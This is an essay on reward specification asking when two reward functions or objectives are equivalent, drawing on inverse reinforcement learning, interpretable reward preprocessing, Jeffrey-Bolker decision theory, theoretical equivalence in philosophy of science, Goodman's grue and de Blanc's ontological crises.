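| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 |
| Assume a soft-optimal demonstrator | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4 |
| Learn the planner without either assumption | 2.6 |

The last row is what we should expect from the argument, because the learner in that version cannot tell whether the demonstrator is maximising a reward or minimising its negative. The learned planners were neural networks, which plan only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that this inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without added noise, where an exact planner always did better. For two of the noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner scored below 10.

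Another reply is to look at more than behaviour. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because few hands beat hers, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so sure. Her action is the same, but her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. Someone who could read the procedure and knew what its internal variables stood for could tell the two cases apart.

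### Rewards that people can read

A good choice of representative also helps a person who checks a learned reward before deployment. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave propose searching the class for the most readable member. Their program shapes the reward and adjusts the potential to minimise an objective. One objective is the average absolute reward, which favours sparse rewards, where most transitions give 0. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.

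For R1, the smallest average absolute reward belongs to the version that gives −0.5 for staying and 0 for everything else. Two other members of the class also have only one nonzero reward:

| Staying in A | Going to B | Each step in B | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | do not wait in A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | go to B |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | be in B |

All three reward functions rank policies alike, but a reader might draw different conclusions from them. If A had a second exit to a dead end, someone who had seen only the first function might think that exit was as good as B.

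Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid. They disguised simple rewards, such as 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, by shaping them, in one case with random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, although the goal was usually easier to see, and rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward.

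In a task where a car has to climb a hill, preprocessing simplified shaped versions of the true reward but left noise in the learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave infer that this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, since shaping could not remove it. A larger equivalence class might produce cleaner plots, but it could also hide errors that matter in another environment. The evidence consists of plots, so it does not show whether the method helps readers find more mistakes.

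In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) considers a teacher who knows the true reward and designs another one for a learner. The new reward should be sparse, so that people can understand it, and informative, so that the learner improves quickly. These aims conflict because a single reward at the goal is easy to understand but slow to learn from, while shaping with the optimal values speeds up learning but requires nonzero rewards almost everywhere. Shaping, which Jenner and Gleave use to simplify a reward, can therefore also make it harder to understand.

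Devidze's method, explicable reward design, picks a reward from the class by optimisation. It balances how clearly the reward separates good actions from bad ones over several time horizons against how sparse the reward is. Devidze reports that the method was effective in both test environments, a grid of rooms and a line on which the agent has to pick up a key before going to the goal. A later version changes the reward as the learner improves, because the most helpful reward depends on what the learner can already do.

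The method requires every optimal policy under the new reward to be optimal under the original, but not the reverse. If two routes are equally good under the original reward, for example, the new one may favour the route that is easier to teach. Because this requirement is not symmetric, it does not divide rewards into equivalence classes. It is enough for a teacher who only wants the learner to end up with an optimal policy, but a person who reads the new reward could wrongly conclude that one of two equally good routes is worse.

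## Whether equivalence can be defined without choosing a language

The language used to specify two equivalent rewards can determine which has the shorter description. If it also determined whether they are equivalent, two researchers using different languages could disagree and both be right. There are three proposals for avoiding this. The first treats objectives as equivalent if they express the same preferences, the second treats them as equivalent if one can be translated into the other, and the third compares them only through the agent's observations and actions.

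### Preferences over lotteries and over propositions

Abel and Ho take the meaning of a reward to be a preference, so the way someone writes the reward down makes no difference. But a preference is always between things of some kind, and the kind affects which utilities count as the same. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, people rank lotteries with given probabilities, and their preferences determine utility up to a positive factor and an added constant.

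The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without such lotteries, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory people rank propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the appeal. A lottery may require a causal connection that doesn't exist, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory needs only propositions like "it will be fine or it will rain", with whatever probabilities the person already gives to each part. If A and B cannot both be true, then

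U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P is probability and U is utility. There are no final outcomes in this theory. One can always divide a proposition further, for example into a swim with cramp and a swim without, and its utility is the weighted average over the parts.

Bolker's axioms require the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous, and they require "A or B" to lie between A and B. The last axiom concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions A and B are equally probable. The test compares "A or C" with "B or C", where C is a third proposition that is incompatible with both A and B and is better or worse than both. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good, A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the result to be the same for every such C.

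Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses the resulting theorems on existence and uniqueness. Preferences that satisfy the axioms have a representation by some P and U. In Broome's statement of the uniqueness theorem, P′ and U′ represent the same preferences exactly when

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d) and P′ = (cU + d)P

for some numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc > 0. The factor cU + d must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for the proposition that is always true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If c is 0, this is the familiar change of scale and zero point, and the probabilities stay the same. Otherwise, probability and utility change together.

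Suppose the possibilities fall into two cells, and every part of a cell has the same utility as the whole. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Old utility | 1 | −1 |
| New probability | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| New utility | 2/3 | −2 |

Suppose one person thinks the two cells are equally likely and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. Another thinks the first cell is three times as likely as the second and gives them utilities of 2/3 and −2. The product of probability and utility is the same for both people, 1/2 for the first cell and −1/2 for the second. Now take a proposition that covers the whole first cell and a third of the second. For the first person, its probability is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and its utility is (1/2 − 1/6)/(2/3) = 0.5. For the second person, its probability is 5/6 and its utility is 0.4. In general, a proposition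 with utility U for the first person has utility U/(1 + U/2) for the second. This always increases with U, so both people rank propositions the same way, and we can't tell them apart by their preferences between propositions.

A lottery can distinguish the two people. If somebody offers a stipulated 50% chance of each cell, the first person values the offer at 0 and the second at −2/3. Declining is worth 0 to both, so the first person is indifferent and the second declines.

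The payoffs (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) order random policies differently. As utilities of three propositions, they can give the same ordering if the probabilities also change. If the propositions have probabilities of 1/3 each under (2, 1, 0), and 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9 under (3, 1, 0), the proposition "first or third" has utility 1 in both cases and ties with the second. All other comparisons also agree, because Bolker's formula with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/3 and d = 4/3 converts the first case into the second. A random policy's probabilities are fixed, so they can't be adjusted this way.

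Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain the looser result by saying that other theories start from a richer set of preferences. The exception is when utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then c must be 0, because any other value makes cU + d negative for some proposition, so probability is unique and utility is fixed up to scale and shift.

Even a richer set of preferences may need an extra assumption. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, people rank acts, which assign an outcome to each state of nature, and their preferences are supposed to yield a unique probability. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which the preferences do not reveal. Someone who is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry may think rain and dry weather equally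 likely, or may give rain a probability of 1/4 and value the prize three times as much when it rains.

Identifying objectives with preferences therefore removes the dependence on notation. But we still have to choose whether the preferences are over lotteries, propositions, acts or policies, and two objectives can be equivalent under one choice but not under another.

### Translation between vocabularies

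Philosophers of science ask a similar question about physical theories. Newton's *Principia* presents the same theory in Latin and in English, but it is less clear whether Lagrange's mechanics, which replaces forces with a function related to energy, is the same theory. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews the proposed answers. One is definitional equivalence, which Clark Glymour introduced into the philosophy of science in the 1970s.

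A theory in this sense consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms. One can add a new word to it by defining the word in the old vocabulary. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's words so that the two enlarged theories have the same consequences. *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2016) gives group theory as an example. One version has symbols for multiplication and the identity element, and another has symbols for multiplication and inverses. The first can define the inverse of x as the element that gives the identity when multiplied by x. The second can define the identity as the element that leaves every other element unchanged under multiplication.

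The two reward languages with the built-in words "inB" and "enterB" are related in the same way, since each can define the other's word. Any reward written in one language therefore has a counterpart in the other that gives the same numbers on every trajectory. This translation only matches R1 and R2 each with its own rewritten version, so it does not establish that R1 is equivalent to R2. That would take a further argument about returns or policy orderings.

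A looser kind of translation would make more theories equivalent. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that two theories with the same observable consequences are the same if replacing the words of one with formulas of the other turns the first into the second. Barrett and Halvorson show that this test counts too many theories as equivalent. Suppose two theories both state that exactly one thing exists. The first states that it is p and leaves open whether it is q, while the second states that it is both p and q. Replacing "p" with "p and q" turns the first theory into the second, although only the second settles whether the thing is q. In the same way, replacing "deliver coffee" with "deliver coffee and avoid the decorations" would turn a lenient objective into a strict one.

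The remedy is to require translations in both directions, such that translating a sentence there and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original. This rules out the example, because the distinction between p and "p and q" is lost in translation. Barrett and Halvorson prove that if two theories have no words in common, this stricter test agrees exactly with definitional equivalence.

But even the stricter test doesn't depend on what the words mean. Suppose one designer's language has the word "reached", for episodes in which the agent gets to B, and another's has the word "missed", for episodes in which it doesn't. The first designer's objective is "reached" and the second's is "missed". Defining "missed" as "reached" translates each objective into the other and back without loss, so they are equivalent under the test, even though an agent pursuing the first would try to get to B and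 an agent pursuing the second would try to avoid it.

Lawrence Sklar raised this objection to Glymour's proposal in 1982. Weatherall illustrates it with the mathematics of Brownian motion, which describes both a grain of pollen in a fluid and prices on a stock market. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, but the two theories are about different things. Weatherall concludes that a translation must also preserve the theories' empirical content, but says it is unclear how to make this requirement precise.

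For objectives, the second proposal can be made precise by requiring a translation to preserve the ranking of policies without changing the policies themselves. This rules out defining "missed" as "reached". But the ranking alone then determines equivalence, so this proposal reduces to the first. A translation is still useful for finding the expression in another language that produces a given ranking.

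Electromagnetism shows another way in which translation depends on an earlier decision. Many different potentials describe the same electromagnetic field, so a field cannot be translated back into a unique potential. The two formulations are therefore not equivalent by Glymour's standard, yet physicists use them interchangeably because they regard all potentials for the same field as the same. Weatherall favours categorical equivalence, which takes this into account. It represents a theory by its models and the arrows between them, which record how models relate and which ones count as the same. Two theories are equivalent if a translation matches their models and arrows, up to this sameness, and preserves empirical content. For two versions of Newtonian gravity, one with a gravitational force and one with curved spacetime, Weatherall finds that their equivalence depends on which models of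 the first version one has already decided to treat as the same.

Suppose one language contains all rewards on transitions and another contains only their canonical forms. Many rewards share a canonical form, so a canonical form doesn't determine the original reward. The two languages are categorically equivalent if arrows connect rewards that differ by shaping and successor redistribution, but not without those arrows. Categorical equivalence can therefore extend a notion of equivalence between rewards from one language to another, but we already need such a notion to choose the arrows.

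### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate, grue, that makes it difficult to exclude the bad translations by allowing only natural ones. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before the end of 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Bleen is defined the same way with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first seen in 2031.

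A language with "green" and "blue" is definitionally equivalent to one with "grue" and "bleen" as long as both can express the date, because each can then define the other's colour words. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same complaint about "green". In their language, "green" means "grue if first observed before the end of 2030, and bleen otherwise".

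The same problem arises when a robot learns to put green stones in a box. If its training ends before 2031, the data fit "collect green stones" and "collect grue stones" equally well. These objectives are not equivalent, because they differ on some stones that the robot may find later. Each objective can be stated with a single colour word in one of the languages but needs a definition with a date in the other, so the length or complexity of the definition cannot show which objective is natural.

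Banning all references to particular times would be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is a legitimate concept in cosmology, and many ordinary objectives have deadlines. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. Even if it did, entrenchment depends on the history of a particular community's language, so it could not provide a standard independent of language.

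Another reply is that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. Perhaps some divisions between things exist in nature, and a good vocabulary follows them. This plausibly explains why "green" is better for making predictions, but it helps less with objectives, because people's goals need not follow natural divisions. A company that is about to change its colours may want green signs until the end of 2030 and blue ones afterwards. People also have objectives about offices, deliveries and legal limits on emissions, none of which are natural kinds.

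Others look for shared structure, the pattern of relations among things regardless of their names. Goodman accepted a standard of this kind for definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that one can define a point in space equally well through sets of straight lines or through shrinking spheres, because the relations between points are the same either way.

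But the pattern may not contain enough information. Rudolf Carnap tried to recover qualities such as colours from similarity alone, by linking any two experiences that share a quality and then grouping experiences that are all linked to one another. Goodman found cases where this fails. For example, suppose one patch is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is red and green. Each pair shares a colour, so Carnap's method puts all three in one group, although no colour appears in all of them. The method also fails to find green if green appears only together with black. Adding more relations to the pattern can solve such cases, but deciding which relations to include is again a choice of vocabulary.

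### Goals that reach beyond the observations

An agent's sensors and motors determine what it can observe and do, so comparing objectives on histories of observations and actions seems to avoid any choice of concepts. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over such histories, and Abel and Ho remark that an agent's wants must then concern its observable experience.

Many goals concern things that an agent's history of actions and observations does not record. Suppose a robot can carry a parcel to a locker, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or press a button to send it by cart. The cart always delivers in one environment and never delivers in another. In both, a green light comes on after either action, whether or not the parcel arrives. If the goal is for the parcel to be in the locker, pressing the button is better in the first environment and carrying is better in the second.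 But each action produces the same history in both environments, so an objective that assigns numbers to histories ranks the actions the same way in both. No such objective is equivalent to the delivery goal in both environments.

If the robot's beliefs are fixed, an objective on histories can still reproduce its choices. Suppose the robot considers the two environments equally likely, and each history's value is the probability of delivery given that history. Carrying is then worth 0.9 and pressing 0.5, as under the original goal. The same method works for any goal about hidden facts if each history's value is the goal's expected value given that history, because averaging these values over histories gives the goal's overall expected value.

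The distinction between the goal and the beliefs disappears. A second robot might be certain that the cart works but care only half as much about parcels that arrive by cart. It would also value carrying at 0.9 and pressing at 0.5. If an engineer installs a camera and the robots see that the cart works, the first robot will start pressing the button and the second will still carry the parcel. This difference does not appear in histories without the camera.

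*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) describes a similar relation between two ways of modelling agents that learn their reward function as they act. In the approach Armstrong uses, a rule determines the correct reward function from the history of actions and observations. In an approach by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, each observation consists of a state, to which the reward function applies, and data about the user's true reward function.

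Armstrong generalises his approach to cover unfinished histories, then informally matches it to the other approach. When the agent cannot influence what the correct reward function is, each approach has a pair of elements that together determine the observations and the reward functions. Armstrong's pair is an environment and a rule, and the other pair is an environment and the user's reward function. The pairs are equivalent, but their individual members are not, because Armstrong's environment contains more information than the other environment and his rule contains less than the user's reward function.

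For example, suppose the user prefers tea to coffee. Everitt and Hutter's approach can put this preference in the user's reward function. Armstrong's can treat it as a fact about the environment and combine it with the rule "reward whatever the user prefers". If we compared the environments and the rewards separately, the two models would seem to differ, although as wholes they describe the same situation. Similarly, preferences in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory determine probability and utility only as a pair.

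Histories also depend partly on a choice of language. Two robots with different cameras have no observations in common, so comparing their objectives on histories requires translating between their sensors' observations.

### When the agent's model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals refer to objects in their model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to.

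De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining goals only on observations, which stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He instead proposes mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution.

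De Blanc chooses this map, φ, together with a second map from the old model to the new one. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, the prediction should be close to the one the new model makes directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence and looks for the two maps with the smallest total.

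In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result of ten runs of a simple search was approximately this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
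|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability 1/2 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third column agrees with common sense, as de Blanc notes. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, and its result is harder to judge. If the agent wanted to be one step from the left end, the third cell should have no value. If it wanted to be a third of the way along the corridor, the second and third cells, which are a quarter and a half of the way along, should perhaps both have some value.

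In the old model, which has four cells, "one step from the left end" and "a third of the way along" refer to the same cell, so goals of reaching the cell described either way rank all policies alike. "Stand at the right end" and "stand in the fourth cell" are also the same goal until the agent discovers the fifth cell. Both descriptions belong to one equivalence class in the old model, so knowing the class isn't enough to tell which one to carry over. The class omits the goal's original wording, which may be the best evidence of what its author would want in the new model.

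De Blanc requires that the names of states make no difference to the map, which limits what any such method can do. Suppose both models contain two states that differ only in whether a gem is real or fake, and that nothing the agent can do or see distinguishes them. Matching real with real and matching real with fake both give a perfect score, so an agent that wants the real gem cannot decide which state in its new model to aim for. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same.

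Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, suggests using the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to avoid defining goals on complete physical states. The agent would instead value propositions it can think about, such as "the coffee has arrived". Tables and chairs would have the same standing as quarks, so a discovery in physics need not leave the value of coffee undefined. A critical review that follows the post agrees that the problem is real, but objects that Demski doesn't explain what language the agent constructs its propositions in or how it updates their values.

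The corridor example supports this objection. To keep "at the right end" separate from "in the fourth cell", the agent needs a proposition such as "at the right end but not in the fourth cell". If the agent is certain the corridor has four cells, this proposition has probability 0, and Broome points out that Bolker's axioms exclude such propositions. So the agent can prepare for the discovery only if it already has words for a longer corridor and considers one possible.

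### Independence from notation and from the objects compared

Translating two objectives into another language does not change whether they are equivalent, provided the translation preserves how each one ranks policies. Let f and g be the rules that turn the expressions of two languages into rankings of the same policies, and let t be a translation from the first language to the second such that g(t(e)) = f(e) for every expression e. Then f(e₁) = f(e₂) exactly when g(t(e₁)) = g(t(e₂)). For example, renaming the nodes of a reward machine, or changing the name "inB" to "enterB", cannot make equivalent objectives inequivalent or the reverse.

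This argument takes the policies and the environment as given. One could avoid choosing them by counting objectives as equivalent only if they agree under every possible choice. Amin and Singh's behavioural equivalence partly does this, because it covers all environments with the same states. But de Blanc's corridor shows that an agent may have to revise even the set of states. If the definition covered every possible model of the world, any two goals that differ in some model would be inequivalent, including "stand at the right end" and "stand in the fourth cell". Equivalence would then mean little more than having the same wording, which would not help someone decide whether a learned reward is good enough to use. The definition would also require a language for specifying all the possible models.

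Requiring agreement on at least one choice of policy set is useless because it would make all objectives equivalent. Any two objectives agree on a set that contains only one policy.

A more promising idea is that one set of objects is special. Broome mentions complete possible worlds as plausible candidates for outcomes whose value doesn't depend on further beliefs. A complete world leaves nothing to be uncertain about. If everyone's preferences ultimately concern such worlds, then two objectives could be equivalent without qualification when they rank all lotteries over worlds the same way.

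This may be right in principle, but it is little help in difficult cases. Comparing objectives across possible worlds requires a description of those worlds, and an objective written in everyday terms may not determine a ranking of worlds described in terms of quantum fields. Weatherall raises a similar difficulty about comparing the predictions of two physical theories, which requires a way to describe situations that does not rely on either theory. For example, it is hard to say what Newtonian gravitation predicts near a black hole, because the theory may be unable to represent one. Even if each objective has a correct ranking of all possible worlds, an engineer with only a learned reward and a model of the environment cannot consult it.

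Someone who plans to use a reward has reasons to care about certain policies and environments. Once they have specified these, whether two rewards rank the policies alike has a definite answer, so equivalence is not a matter of taste. If one engineer calls R1 and R2 equivalent because she will use a discount factor of 0.5, and another denies it because he will use 0.9, both can be right without changing their notation.
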